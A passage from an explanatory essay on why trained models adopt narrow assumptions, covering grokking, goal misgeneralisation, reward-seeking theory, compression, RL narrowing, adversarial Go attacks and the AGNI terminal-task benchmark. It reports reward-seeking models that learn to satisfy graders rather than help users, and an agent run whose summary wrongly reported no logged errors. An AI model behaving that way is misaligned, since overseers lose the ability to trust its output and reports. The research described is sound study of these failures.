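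This is why longer training can turn a general solution back into a narrow one. The complexity penalty stays fixed while the evidence keeps growing, so the better fit eventually wins. Setting $\eta$ to zero gives the time of the switch,

$$N^* = \left(\frac{\text{complexity penalty}}{\gamma\,\Delta L}\right)^{1/(1-\alpha)}.$$

Adding tasks increases the numerator and reduces the denominator, and because the exponent is greater than one, it delays the switch disproportionately. If there are so many tasks that the two solutions make almost the same predictions on them, $\Delta L$ is close to zero and the switch may never happen.

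Wurgaft and colleagues tested the equation on regression, classification and urns with several types of ball. They fitted only $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$, on some of the training conditions. In all three problems, the predicted weights correlated at 0.98 or higher with where the transformers' behaviour lay between the two solutions. Wider networks had a smaller complexity penalty and memorised more, which agrees with the effect of size on the threshold in regression.

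The urn experiments and those of Raventós and colleagues gave different results for models trained on many tasks. In the urn experiments, these models still drifted slowly towards the narrow solution as training went on. Raventós and colleagues trained small models for four times as long as usual, and their threshold did not move. Both observations could be right if the switch to the narrow solution takes longer than anyone trained. The measured threshold would then depend partly on how long the models were trained.

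### A theory of when specialisation starts

Wurgaft's equation assumes a preference for simplicity and has constants that somebody must fit. Cagnetta and Christensen (2026), in *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation*, derive the timing from the data alone for a problem much like the urns. Every document has one of $D$ topics. A topic is a list of probabilities for $K$ words, and the document consists of $T$ random draws from that list. If the model has read $t$ words of a new document, and word $a$ has occurred $C_a$ times, the general solution predicts it next with probability

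$$\frac{C_a + 1}{t + K}.$$

The broad urn learner used the same rule when it predicted red with probability 61/102, with two colours in place of words. The narrow solution instead stores all $D$ topics and infers which one the document belongs to.

The general solution is one of a family of simple rules with about $K^2$ parameters, while the narrow one requires about $DK$. Since a learner needs a certain amount of data per parameter, the general solution comes first if there are enough topics. After $N$ training documents, the best possible learner's average loss exceeds that of the finished narrow solution by about

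$$\frac{D(K-1)}{2NT},$$

so specialisation begins roughly when the number of training words, $NT$, passes $DK$. With 512 topics and 32 words, that is 16,384 words, or 128 documents of 128 words each. One-layer transformers switched at the predicted scale for many combinations of $D$ and $K$, without any fitted constants. Beyond that scale their loss on new topics rose steeply.

Cagnetta and Christensen conclude that the switch is inevitable as the data grow, unless a limit on parameters or training keeps the model at the general stage. This is nearly the reverse of step 2, because in their setting a developer on a tight budget gets the general solution, while one who can afford much more data from the same topics gets the narrow one.

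Once learned, the narrow solution needs to read fewer words to predict well on familiar topics. The number it needs to recognise one of $D$ known topics grows only with the logarithm of $D$. With $K$ possible words, the general solution's loss on the next word is still about $(K-1)/(2t)$ nats above the minimum after it has read $t$ words. For $K = 64$, that is about 0.07 bits after 630 words. If documents are short, or early mistakes matter a lot, the narrow solution is better for familiar topics.

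One result is also relevant to step 3, although the paper doesn't present it that way. With 64 words and only 32 topics, the trained transformer's loss on new topics was higher than that of a predictor that gives every word a probability of 1/64. A calibrated predictor's expected loss equals the entropy of its predictions, which is highest when all words are equally probable, so it can't do worse than that on average. The transformer was therefore overconfident on new topics. Someone reading only its probabilities would have had no reason to suspect that the topic was new.

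Real training also changes over time, for example when a developer alternates between kinds of task. In a comment on *Optimisation over non-stationary distributions creates weirder minds*, an online essay from 2026, a researcher describes a regression experiment in which the set of tasks kept changing during training. Some models learned the general method, while others memorised the current tasks and updated their memory after each change. Models kept memorising more often when the tasks changed more slowly. A planner trained on data in which the closures change once a year might also keep memorising the current closures.

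### When memorising stops being efficient

In 2023, Vikrant Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied efficiency pressure within a single task to explain grokking, in which a network memorises its training examples and only much later begins to answer new ones correctly. They described the network as containing two circuits (groups of parameters that carry out a computation), one for memorising and one for the general method. They called a circuit efficient if it gives the right answers high scores with small parameters. Weight decay constantly shrinks the parameters, so the more efficient circuit gradually replaces the other.

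The size of the dataset determines which circuit is more efficient. A memorising circuit has to store every example, whereas a general method for adding two numbers needs the same parameters however many sums there are. If storing a sum took one unit of parameter size and the general method took 1,000, memorising would be more efficient for fewer than 1,000 sums. Varma and colleagues used the term "critical dataset size" for the point at which the two circuits are equally efficient.

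They tested this on modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face. They took networks that had already learned the general method and trained them further on a dataset below the critical size. The networks went back to memorising, and their accuracy on new sums fell sharply. The researchers called this ungrokking. It is good evidence for a limited version of step 2, because pressure for small parameters replaced a general solution with a narrow one. Above the critical size, the same pressure favours the general solution. A planner under this kind of pressure will probably store three detours if a town has had only three closures in ten years, but if there have been 3,000 different closures, learning to search the map takes less room than storing a detour for each.

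Longer training leads towards the general solution in grokking but can lead away from it in Wurgaft's regression experiments, probably because of how well each solution fits the training data. In grokking, the narrow and general circuits can both fit the arithmetic examples perfectly, so training eventually favours the general circuit, which is more efficient. In the regression problems, the narrow solution predicts the training tasks better, so the evidence for it keeps growing.

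### Goals that the training leaves open

An agent trained by reinforcement learning can also learn a narrow assumption about what it is supposed to achieve. The classic example is CoinRun, a platform game in which the coin was always at the far right end of the level during training. In 2022 Lauro Langosco and colleagues moved the coin and found that agents still avoided obstacles as well as before, but often ran past the coin to the end of the level. Researchers call it goal misgeneralisation when an agent stays competent in new conditions but pursues a goal that nobody intended.

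The agents had no way to learn the difference between "get the coin" and "get to the end", because both earned the same reward in every training level. Placing the coin at random in a few per cent of the levels made the failure much less common. That change takes almost no effort once somebody has thought of it, so CoinRun is weak evidence that the cost of generality produces narrow assumptions. It is better evidence that they can also arise when training leaves out some easily added variation.

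Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied this ambiguity on a much larger scale. Their agents moved through small mazes, each containing a goal object such as a red cross. Twelve agents learned a single goal, and another 96 learned one goal and then a different one. Brown and Young then put two objects in each maze and recorded which one the agent reached first. They tested all 276 possible pairs, including pairs with colours and shapes the agents had never seen.

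The agents had fairly consistent preferences, although nothing in their training determined how they should choose. Brown and Young gave each object a score, similar to a chess rating. For about 90 per cent of the pairs held back from the fitting, the scores correctly predicted which object an agent would choose more often. An agent trained to reach a red cross usually favoured shape over colour, which fits earlier findings about this type of network. The training data supported going by shape and going by colour equally, so the preference must have come from the network's inductive bias.

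After an agent had learned a new goal, it also still tended to favour features of the old one, even when they had nothing to do with its new reward. If the two goals shared a feature, such as being red, the agent valued that feature more and learned less about the new features. Reversing the order of training could substantially change the agent's final preferences. Brown and Young showed that a model with a few hidden variables could predict these preferences from an agent's training history, even for kinds of training that the model had not been fitted to. Engineers could use such a method to identify an assumption before the agent meets a situation where it is false.

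A check for crashes or aimless behaviour would miss an agent that consistently prefers the wrong object, because the agent still moves purposefully and finishes on time. Comparing the object it reached with the intended one would reveal the mistake immediately, but in many real tasks the intended result is hard to specify.

### Strategies that spread because they earn reward

The Price equation, borrowed from evolutionary biology, describes how a trait such as running to the end of the level spreads. If $z_i$ measures the trait in attempt $i$, and $w_i$ is the weight that training gives to that attempt relative to the average, the trait's average level changes by

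$$\Delta\bar z = \operatorname{Cov}(w,z) + \operatorname{E}[w\,\Delta z].$$

The covariance is the effect of selection, and is positive if attempts with more of the trait earn more reward. The other term covers changes in the trait itself as attempts are passed on. Suppose half of an agent's attempts run to the end and earn an average reward of 0.8, while the rest earn 0.4. If training copied attempts in proportion to their reward and changed nothing else, the share that run to the end would rise from 50 to 67 per cent. The covariance doesn't depend on whether the trait caused the reward, so a trait that merely accompanies success spreads as fast as one that causes it.

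*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tested this on a language model trained by reinforcement learning to solve school mathematics problems. The traits were features of the model's internal activity, and the reward depended only on whether the answer was correct. A feature's initial correlation with reward was associated with whether the feature then rose or fell, but not closely with the size or path of the change. The Price equation accurately accounted for the changes.

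More variety in training has so far been the remedy for narrowness, but it also changes which broad strategies are worth learning, and some of those are dangerous. The main example is reward-seeking, in which a model reasons about how its work will be graded and then does whatever should score well. In *Physics of RL*, a 2026 essay, Alexander Meinke of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research uses a toy model to examine when reward-seeking should emerge.

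In the toy model, each attempt at a task uses either reward-seeking or a local skill that works without considering grading. An extreme local skill would be a table of the right actions for every training environment. Each approach improves with practice, and the model gets more practice at the one it uses more often. Improvements in one environment also transfer partly to others. If reward-seeking gives an advantage on average and transfers at least as well as the local skills, adding environments helps reward-seeking more. This is because every environment gives practice in predicting what a grader will reward, while a trick for one game may be useless in the next.

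This leads to a critical diversity, the number of environments above which reward-seeking dominates by the end of training. In the simulations, each halving of the initial probability of reward-seeking raised the critical diversity by about the same factor. Reward-seeking that starts out rare can therefore still come to dominate if developers keep adding environments.

Meinke warns that many of the toy model's assumptions are unrealistic. For instance, it assumes that getting better at a task through local skills does nothing to improve reward-seeking on that task, and that every attempt belongs entirely to one approach. A reader of the essay proposed adding a penalty for each skill. Reward-seeking would then win if it replaced hundreds of local skills, because the total penalty would be smaller. If it still needed all of those skills, it would only add to the penalty, and there would be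 no reason to learn it. Varma and colleagues asked the same question about arithmetic, and its omission seems to me the most important gap in the toy model.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, makes such arguments testable by experiment. Its framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, splits a change in how common a trait is into the training pressures behind it. The team verified the framework on several training pipelines and models. Researchers could use such measurements to test whether more varied training favours reward-seeking, as the toy model suggests.

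If the toy model is right, developers who add environments to make a planner less narrow may get one that generalizes in the wrong way. A reward-seeking planner might handle closed bridges, floods and parades because it has learned to work out what the grader checks in each case. But it still depends on an assumption about its environment, that output which scores well with the grader also helps the driver. Training it on more towns doesn't test that assumption if the same sort of grader scores all of them. When the assumption fails, the failure may well be quiet, because the planner has learned to produce output that passes the checks.

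Meinke notes that a reward-seeker might behave well in new conditions, for example if it asks itself what a good grader would want there. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes reward-seeking as one of several simple motivations that fit training as well as possible, and says it is far from certain that any of them will arise. Developers can also influence which strategies are common before reinforcement learning begins, and Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* illustrates how such strategies can become even more common during it.

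### From small models to large ones

The thresholds don't carry over to large language models. Nobody knows how to count the tasks in a collection of web pages, as Raventós and colleagues point out, so a figure like 16,384 has no obvious equivalent. Angles between tasks are no easier to define. The regression and topic experiments also involve two possible solutions, whereas a large model can combine many partial ones, which Wurgaft and colleagues name as a limitation of their analysis. Brown and Young's agents were small image networks in mazes.

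The direction of the effects is more likely to carry over. In a network of any size, storing many separate cases takes more room than storing one method, and extra training on the same cases rewards whatever fits them best. Meinke reports that reward-seeking reasoning has already emerged in practice without anyone setting out to create it. This is some direct evidence that it can happen in large models, but it doesn't confirm that varied training was the cause.

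A large model may also be narrow in some conditions and general in others. Cagnetta and Christensen made all their topics equally common, but real training data contain some conditions millions of times and others only once or twice. By their reasoning, a model could have specialised long ago in the common conditions and still use a general method for the rare ones. A planner like that would cope with an unfamiliar town, where it has to read the map, but go wrong on the High Bridge, which it has crossed a million times.

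## What breadth costs in large models, and what cost-cutting removes

Languages give the cleanest measurements of step 1 in large models, because a developer can add languages to the training text and check whether the model gets worse at the ones it already covered. Conneau, Khandelwal and colleagues did this with models of a fixed size in *Unsupervised Cross-lingual Representation Learning at Scale* (2019). Going from 7 languages to 15 improved the results, especially for languages with little training text, but adding more made them worse. Average accuracy on a test of whether one sentence follows from another fell from 71.8 per cent with 7 languages to 67.7 per cent with 100.

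"Unsupervised Cross-lingual Representation Learning at Scale" uses the term "curse of multilinguality" for the drop in performance when a model of fixed size is trained on too many languages. The paper attributes the drop to limited capacity, since each added language leaves fewer parameters for the others. A wider model trained on 30 languages did as well as the original trained on 7, but an even wider one trained on 100 still lagged behind.

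Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025), in *ATLAS*, ran 774 training experiments with models of up to 8 billion parameters, and worked out how much larger a model must be to add languages without getting worse. They fitted the loss on one language to the formula

$$L - L_0 = a\,K^{\phi} N^{-\alpha} + b\,K^{\psi} D^{-\beta}.$$

Here $K$ is the number of languages, $N$ the number of parameters and $D$ the amount of training text in that language. The other symbols are constants from the fit. The fitted value of $\phi$ was 0.11, so extra languages use up capacity. But $\psi$ was −0.04, which means that each language needs slightly less text of its own when the model also learns others. To cover four times as many languages with no loss of performance, a developer needs a model 1.4 times as large and 2.74 times as much text in total, which multiplies the training computation by about 3.8.

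A developer who only needs the original languages would use 3.8 times as much training computation for no benefit. Covering all the languages with four separate models would take four times the computation and four times the parameters, if each group of languages is about as hard as the first. The single model takes slightly less training computation than the four and about a third of the storage, but every request runs through a model 40 per cent larger than a separate model would be.

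Not every study finds that adding languages harms a model's performance. In *Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining*, Foroutan, Teiletche and colleagues (2025) trained models with 3 billion parameters on 25 to 400 languages, keeping English at 40 per cent of the text. When the other languages appeared in their natural proportions, the loss on English was 2.678 with both 25 and 400 languages. When the training favoured rare languages, it rose from 2.675 to 2.707. The first result is a fairly weak test, because most of the added languages contributed very little text and probably didn't compete much for capacity.

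Adding languages seems to do even less harm in later stages of training. In *English is Not All You Need* (2026), adding them after the main training generally helped or made no difference. The only clear decline was in the smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, when it had to call other software. Step 1 therefore holds for languages in a model of fixed size, but the loss in performance is modest and shrinks as models grow.

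### Experts inside a general model

Developers can also add capacity without adding much computation by using a mixture-of-experts model, in which part of each layer consists of many small networks called experts. A router sends each token (a word or piece of a word) to only a few experts, whereas an ordinary "dense" model uses all its parameters on every token.

The savings in computation are large. In *Towards Greater Leverage*, Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a mixture with 17.5 billion parameters that uses 0.85 billion per token. With less than a seventh of the computation, it matched a dense model of 6.1 billion parameters trained on the same text, though it needs almost three times as much storage. At the scale of current products, the larger model in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, has 1.6 trillion parameters and uses 49 billion, or 3 per cent, per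 token.

Using experts also reduces the harm from added breadth. Dag, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Multilingual Mixture-of-Experts*, expanded training from 12 languages to 200 while keeping the amount of text per language the same. In dense models, the loss on the original 12 rose by 0.080, so the typical probability of the correct next token fell by about 8 per cent. With 32 experts, the loss rose by 0.014, or 83 per cent less. Two repeats at one model size gave reductions of 83 and 66 per cent. The models were small, with at most 590 million active parameters, and the benefit didn't carry over to every downstream test.

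Their most interesting result for step 3 came from expanding a model from 50 languages to 200. Returning the average loss on the original 50 to its earlier level took 1.92 times the computation, and 32 of those languages were still worse than before. A configuration that restored all 50 took 2.32 times the computation. A developer who tracked only the average, as is common, would have stopped too early and missed the decline in most of the original languages. The result doesn't tell us whether the model would be overconfident in those languages.

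In *EMO*, Wang, Bhagia and Min (2026) found that the parts of standard models called "experts" tend to specialise in things like prepositions and punctuation rather than subjects like mathematics or biology. Almost any task therefore needs most of the experts. Keeping only the 25 per cent of experts most relevant to a subject lowered a standard model's accuracy by about 10 percentage points.

They then trained a model in which all the tokens of a document had to share a limited pool of experts. This caused the experts to specialise by subject, and keeping 25 per cent of them now lowered accuracy by only about 1 point. The full model was about as good as the standard one.

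Loading only some of a model's experts saves memory, but it also creates a new way for efficiency pressure to produce narrow systems. An operator who loads only the mathematics experts has built in the assumption that every request will be about mathematics. The general model was available, but the operator kept a specialist because it uses less memory.

### Whether specialists still win

Goldfeder and colleagues compare AI systems to organisms, among which a generalist has traits for many environments but never the ideal combination for any one of them. If Sutton's bitter lesson is right, general methods should still overtake specialists as computation gets cheaper. The evidence varies a lot with the kind of data.

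*The Illusion of Replacement* (Rezaee, 2026) reviewed 186 papers on whether language models can replace specialised models for data such as tables, graphs, time series, molecules and proteins. Rezaee found no evidence that they can do so in general, though they were competitive when there were few training examples and on knowledge graphs (networks of facts) whose entries come with text descriptions. Where researchers had directly tested cases in which a language model seemed to match a specialised one, the language model had extra information, had probably seen the test data before, or had passed the real computation to another program.

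The review describes a study in which Tan and colleagues removed the language models from three well-known forecasting systems built around them. The resulting systems were orders of magnitude smaller and forecast as well or better. A very general model can also depend on a narrow assumption about its input. In another study in the review, Fatemi and colleagues gave a language model the same graphs and the same questions, and varied only how they described the graphs in words. Accuracy changed by between 4.8 and 61.8 percentage points, depending on the task. A street map is a graph too, so a route planner built on a language model might work well with one description of a town and badly with another.

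One person screened the papers for the review, and a check against an independent rater showed only moderate agreement. The review also includes papers from as far back as 2016, so some of the language models it covers are much weaker than today's.

General models have largely displaced specialists where the input is already text or code, but specialists are still used in training. DeepSeek trained separate expert models for several domains, including mathematics and coding, then trained one general model to imitate more than ten of them. Customers get the general model. According to *DeepSeek-V4*, chatbots have usually relied on a separate small model for tasks such as deciding whether to search the web. For efficiency, DeepSeek gave these tasks to its general model, which has already processed the conversation, whereas a small model would have to process it again.

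Longpre and colleagues made another comparison, with a less obvious result. They wanted a good model with 2 billion parameters for a single language, and either trained it from scratch or started from an existing multilingual model. Starting from the multilingual model was better for budgets below about 144 billion tokens. Above 283 billion, training from scratch won for every language they tested. So a developer with little money does best to adapt a generalist, while one with plenty can afford a true specialist. (This leaves out the cost of the multilingual model, which somebody else has already paid.)

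Sutton's bitter lesson favors methods that learn over knowledge that people build in, and a language model's failure on tables doesn't refute it. One of the strongest systems in Rezaee's review is TabPFN, a model for tables that contains no language model. It gets most of its assumptions from training on a huge number of synthetic tasks rather than from its architecture, and with some data preparation it also works for time series and graphs. That seems much closer to what Sutton had in mind. However, researchers who work on proteins and chemistry tried text-only models first and then put structural information back in, so some built-in assumptions are still useful in those fields.

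### Shrinking a finished model

After training a model, developers often reduce the cost of running it. Pruning removes the parameters that seem to matter least. Quantisation stores each parameter with fewer bits, for example 4 instead of 16. Distillation trains a new model, usually a smaller one, to imitate the original.

In 2019 Sara Hooker and colleagues pruned image classifiers and found that average accuracy barely changed, while the losses fell mostly on a small share of the images, often unusual examples of their category. We should expect this if a method removes whatever contributes least to the average.

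Recent results for language models are less uniform. The scores below, in per cent, come from *UniComp* (2026), a comparison of compression methods. MMLU consists of exam questions. In HellaSwag, the model chooses the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene. GSM8K contains school mathematics problems, and MATH-500 contains harder ones.

| Model | MMLU | HellaSwag | GSM8K | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
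| Llama-3.1-8B, original | 61.4 | 79.1 | 76.8 | 30.2 |
| Pruned | 48.3 | 71.7 | 36.9 | 8.4 |
| Quantised | 61.2 | 79.2 | 73.3 | 22.0 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, original | 71.8 | 80.4 | 86.7 | 75.6 |
| Quantised, standard samples | 70.8 | 79.6 | 86.6 | 72.2 |
| Quantised, reasoning samples | 68.0 | 54.7 | 84.5 | 73.8 |

Pruning damaged Llama enough that any ordinary test would show it. Quantisation did much less damage: it barely affected performance on exam questions and everyday scenes, and did most of its harm on the hardest mathematics.

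The last two rows are the best evidence here for step 2. A compression method runs sample text through the model to find out which parameters matter. (Engineers call this text calibration data, which is unrelated to calibrated confidence.) When the samples were reasoning problems, Qwen's score on hard mathematics rose slightly, but its score on everyday scenes fell by 25 points. In effect, the compressed model depends on its users asking the sort of question that was in the samples. An engineer who checked only MATH-500 would have preferred the narrower version. The same change lowered Llama's score on everyday scenes by about 7 points, so the size of the effect varies a lot between models.

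*Frequency Matters* (2026) raises the related concern that a small sample of text will omit rare words and the unusual contexts that strongly activate parts of the model. It proposes picking samples that cover as much of the vocabulary as possible. This takes little effort, which suggests that some of the narrowness comes from careless sampling rather than compression itself.

Training a smaller model from the start can also sacrifice rare knowledge. DeepSeek released a small version of its model, Flash, with less than a fifth as many parameters as the large version, Pro. Before the final stages of training, Flash scored 88.7 per cent on MMLU, a set of exam questions, and Pro scored 90.1. On a test of short factual questions, Flash scored 30.1 and Pro 55.2, so comparing them on MMLU alone would badly underestimate the difference in their factual knowledge. Reasoning suffered less, and the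 finished Flash came close to Pro on reasoning tasks when it was allowed more computation per question.

Distillation might lose breadth in a different way. DeepSeek's general model learns by reducing the divergence $D(\text{student}\,\|\,\text{teacher})$, the measure that gave the distance between the urns, but with the learner's probabilities in first place. Suppose a teacher recommends each of two good detours half the time. A student that always recommends the first has a divergence of only $\ln 2$, or about 0.69. With the two models in the opposite order, the divergence would be infinite, because the student never gives an answer that the teacher often gives. A student with room for both detours still does best by learning both, since its divergence is then zero. But one that is short of capacity loses fairly little by dropping one. This follows from the formula, and whether DeepSeek's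 model lost any variety this way is an empirical question. (Models that learn from the same teacher may also share its errors.)

These are all losses of breadth or accuracy, which don't by themselves make a failure quiet. *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs* (2025) reports that storing parameters in 4 or 8 bits caused no substantial change in a model's confidence or calibration, which counts against the idea that quantisation makes failures quieter. An unchanged average could still hide overconfidence on rare inputs, which is where the work of Hooker and colleagues suggests looking for it.

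### Reinforcement learning and the range of solutions

Reinforcement learning can narrow a model without removing any parameters. In the version that developers use for mathematics and code, the model attempts each problem several times, a program checks the answers, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025), by Yue and colleagues, compares models before and after this training using pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. The trained models solved more problems when given few attempts, but the original "base" models caught up and overtook them when both had tens or hundreds.

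Some invented numbers show how this can happen. Suppose a base model solves each of 100 problems on 5 per cent of its attempts. After training, it solves 60 of them on 90 per cent of its attempts and never solves the other 40. With one attempt per problem, the base model solves about 5 problems and the trained model about 54. With 100 attempts per problem, the base model solves about 99 and the trained model still solves only 60.

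This looks a lot like Millidge's trade-off. The base model finds solutions by trial and error. Training does that work in advance, so the trained model needs far less computation per solution, but it may lose solutions that its training didn't reward.

The measure can overstate a model's ability, because a model can reach the right answer by bad reasoning and more attempts give it more chances to be lucky. If a guess is right 2 per cent of the time, 100 guesses will include a right one 87 per cent of the time. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) therefore counts a solution only if the reasoning is also correct. By that standard, reinforcement learning helped at every number of attempts. This weakens the claim that training removes real abilities, at least in mathematics, where it is easy to get the right answer by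 luck.

Researchers still disagree about whether the current training method expands a base model's range of solutions. *The Invisible Leash* (2025) concludes that it mainly preserves that range, but notes that other researchers see this only in fields where the base model was already well trained. The range is hard to expand partly because training has nothing to reinforce unless an attempt succeeds. If a model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, a batch of 16 has less than a 2 per cent chance of containing a success. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) accepts that standard training has this problem, but argues that a curriculum, which gives the training some outside structure, can take a model beyond its original range. If so, the narrowing comes from one cheap training method, and developers can avoid it by spending more.

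A model can also lose variety without losing the ability to cope with new conditions. In 2023 Robert Kirk and colleagues compared models trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback with models that had only learned to imitate good answers. The models trained with feedback gave much less varied answers but did better on new kinds of input. Similarly, a planner that always words its directions the same way, or always picks the same good route, is not necessarily worse at handling a closed bridge.

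The evidence on quiet failure comes from the studies in which further training left models worse calibrated or less willing to decline. None of the pass@k experiments measures it, because a program checks every answer and catches every wrong one. Where no checker exists, lost variety could add to the problem. People often ask a model the same question several times and trust the answer if the replies agree. If training has left the planner with one favourite way across the river, all five of its suggested routes will use the High Bridge, and the operator may take their agreement as a sign that the bridge is open.

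## Tests that change one condition of a task

A route planner that assumes a bridge is open can pass every test run while the bridge is open. The most direct way to expose the assumption is to close the bridge, change nothing else and check the routes. Researchers have run similar tests on game-playing programs, on models that give taxi directions and, in 2026, on language models that carry out whole tasks on a computer.

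### Rings of stones in Go

The best-known early result comes from Go, a board game that programs have played much better than people for years. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes a program trained only to beat KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program. The attacker got KataGo to build a ring of stones and then captured it. It won 97 per cent of its games against one 2022 version, and could win even when KataGo used ten million steps of search per move. One author learned to play this way without a computer's help and beat several superhuman programs.

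KataGo learned mainly by playing against itself, and rings of stones rarely matter in those games. A simple way of judging whether stones are safe could therefore be right in nearly every training position and still fail for rings.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested ways of removing this weakness. KataGo's developers had begun starting well under 1 per cent of its practice games from positions with rings. After that, KataGo never lost to the original attacker. But when Tseng and colleagues trained the attacker further, using 8 per cent as much computation as the defence, it won 92 per cent of its games with a slight variant of the old method. After they ran nine alternating rounds of attack and defence, a new attacker still won 81 per cent of games, using less than 5 per cent of the computation that had gone into the defender. Using a different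 type of network didn't help either, which suggests that the weakness came from the training and not from one network's inductive bias.

In CoinRun, moving the coin in a few per cent of the levels fixed most of the problem. In Go, adding the missing positions protected KataGo only against rings much like those it had trained on, although people find the variants about equally easy to handle. The latest KataGo version in these tests is from May 2024. Go is therefore better evidence than CoinRun that covering more conditions takes more resources. It is weaker evidence about ordinary changes such as roadworks, because an attacker searches for the worst possible position. Go is also weak evidence for step 3, because a lost game is hard to overlook.

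### Taxi routes with forced detours

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) built a system very similar to the route planner. They trained transformers on turn-by-turn routes through Manhattan to predict each turn between a given start and destination. A model trained on shortest paths found the true shortest route 97 per cent of the time.

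The next test forced detours. Every street stayed open, but each turn the model chose had a fixed chance of being replaced by a random legal turn. When that chance was 1 per cent, the share of valid routes fell from 99 to 69 per cent. The training routes averaged about 40 turns, so roughly a third of routes would contain at least one replacement, and a single detour seems usually to have been enough to make a route invalid. When the chance was 10 per cent, only 8 per cent of routes were valid.

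A model trained on random walks through the city did far better. It still produced valid routes 74 per cent of the time when random turns replaced three quarters of its choices. This model was 17 times as large as the shortest-path model and trained on about 40 times as much text, but the variety of its training routes explains the difference. Another model of the same size, trained on 14 times as much text as the shortest-path model, saw only shortest paths with small variations. Its share of valid routes fell to 52 per cent when random turns replaced just 1 per cent of its choices.

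Vafa and colleagues reconstructed the street map that each model's routes implied, found streets with impossible directions, and concluded that the models had no coherent map. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the internal activity of the same kind of models and found this conclusion only partly right. They could identify 99.6 per cent of intersections with at least 90 per cent accuracy from the random-walk model's internal activity. That model had a good map but sometimes lost track of its position, mostly late in a long ride when the destination was still far away. Strengthening the signal for its true position raised its success on a severe detour test from 63 to 72 per cent. They could identify only 13 per cent of intersections that accurately from the shortest-path model, which scored zero on the same test.

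The shortest-path model fits Millidge's argument well, because it could do well in training without a full map. The random-walk model had the information but used it unreliably. A much narrower network trained on random walks scored 78 per cent on the detour test, better than the large one, so smaller size did no harm here.

The random-walk model's routes wander and often overshoot the destination. Beckmann and colleagues found a single direction in its internal activity that shifts it between wandering and heading straight for the goal, so the wandering may not be an unavoidable result of generality. They also found that the model represents intersections with the same legal turns in similar ways, so when it mistakes one intersection for another, its next turn is often still legal. These errors are hard to notice but mostly harmless, because the model usually recovers its position afterwards.

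### How AGNI breaks an assumption

Forced detours work for taxi routes because we know what a route depends on, but a language model that repairs software or analyses files may depend on hundreds of conditions that nobody has listed. *When Successful Strategies Fail* (Singh, Shrivastava et al., 2026) presents a method, AGNI (Assumption-Guided Novelty Injection), that finds such conditions by examining successful runs.

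They tested agents that work by typing commands into a computer's terminal. Each task consists of an instruction, an environment (a self-contained computer system with its own files and programs) and a script that grades the result. AGNI uses the language model GPT-5.5 for most of the work:

1. GPT-5.5 attempts the ordinary task eight times. AGNI keeps the task only if at least one attempt succeeds.
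2. GPT-5.5 reads the attempts and lists conditions that they relied on but that the instruction doesn't guarantee. For example, a run may have saved a file on the assumption that a folder was writable.
3. It proposes a change that makes one condition false, such as making the folder read-only, and builds the changed environment together with a solution that works there.
4. AGNI runs the old and new solutions in the changed environment. It keeps the change only if the new solution passes and the old one fails.
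5. GPT-5.5 attempts the changed task eight times. At least one attempt must succeed, each successful attempt must show that the agent adapted to the change, and no attempt may cheat.

The instruction and the grading criteria stay the same throughout, and the agent gets no warning of the change.

One task requires the agent to start a server in the background. Agents usually do this with a standard command called nohup, so AGNI intercepts that command with a script that prevents the server from launching. In one run, GPT-5.4-mini read the error log, identified nohup as the obstacle and started the server without it. In another, it kept trying nohup and never got the server working.

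That failure is easy to notice, because the terminal prints an error. In another task, the agent must count the errors and warnings in log files, and AGNI saved the files in a different text encoding. An ordinary search for "ERROR" then finds nothing and reports no problem. One run of GPT-5.4-mini inspected the raw bytes, recognised the encoding and counted correctly. A run of GPT-5.5 treated the zero counts as suspicious, but repeated the same kind of search and concluded that the words were absent. Anyone who relied on its summary would have thought the system had logged no errors.

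### The adaptation gap

Singh and colleagues call the loss from an unannounced change the adaptation gap. The disclosure gain is how much of the loss disappears when the instruction states what has changed, without advice on what to do about it. If $P$ is the share of attempts that succeed, then

$$\Delta_{\text{adapt}} = P_{\text{ordinary}} - P_{\text{changed}}, \qquad \Delta_{\text{disc}} = P_{\text{disclosed}} - P_{\text{changed}}.$$

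Seven models attempted each task five times. The three task sets contain 140, 118 and 87 pairs of ordinary and changed tasks. The table gives success rates in per cent before and after the change.

| Model | Endless Terminals | TB-Lite | Terminal-Bench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 97.0 → 74.5 | 93.2 → 71.7 | 88.8 → 79.7 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 94.5 → 61.9 | 65.0 → 39.5 | 75.9 → 46.6 |
| Kimi-2.6 | 92.7 → 74.7 | 83.6 → 58.3 | 73.8 → 61.4 |
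| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 89.4 → 74.2 | 70.2 → 49.3 | 66.0 → 54.0 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 78.6 → 29.4 | 52.7 → 17.6 | 28.0 → 13.3 |
| Grok-4.20 | 71.9 → 35.5 | 48.3 → 16.6 | 40.0 → 16.6 |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 64.5 → 23.6 | 32.4 → 10.3 | 21.1 → 6.9 |
| Average | 84.1 → 53.4 | 63.6 → 37.6 | 56.2 → 39.8 |

Every model did worse on the changed tasks, and ordinary scores only imperfectly predicted how much worse. On Endless Terminals, the more brittle of two models had the higher ordinary score. GPT-5.4-mini beat Kimi-2.6 by about 2 points before the changes and trailed it by 13 afterwards.

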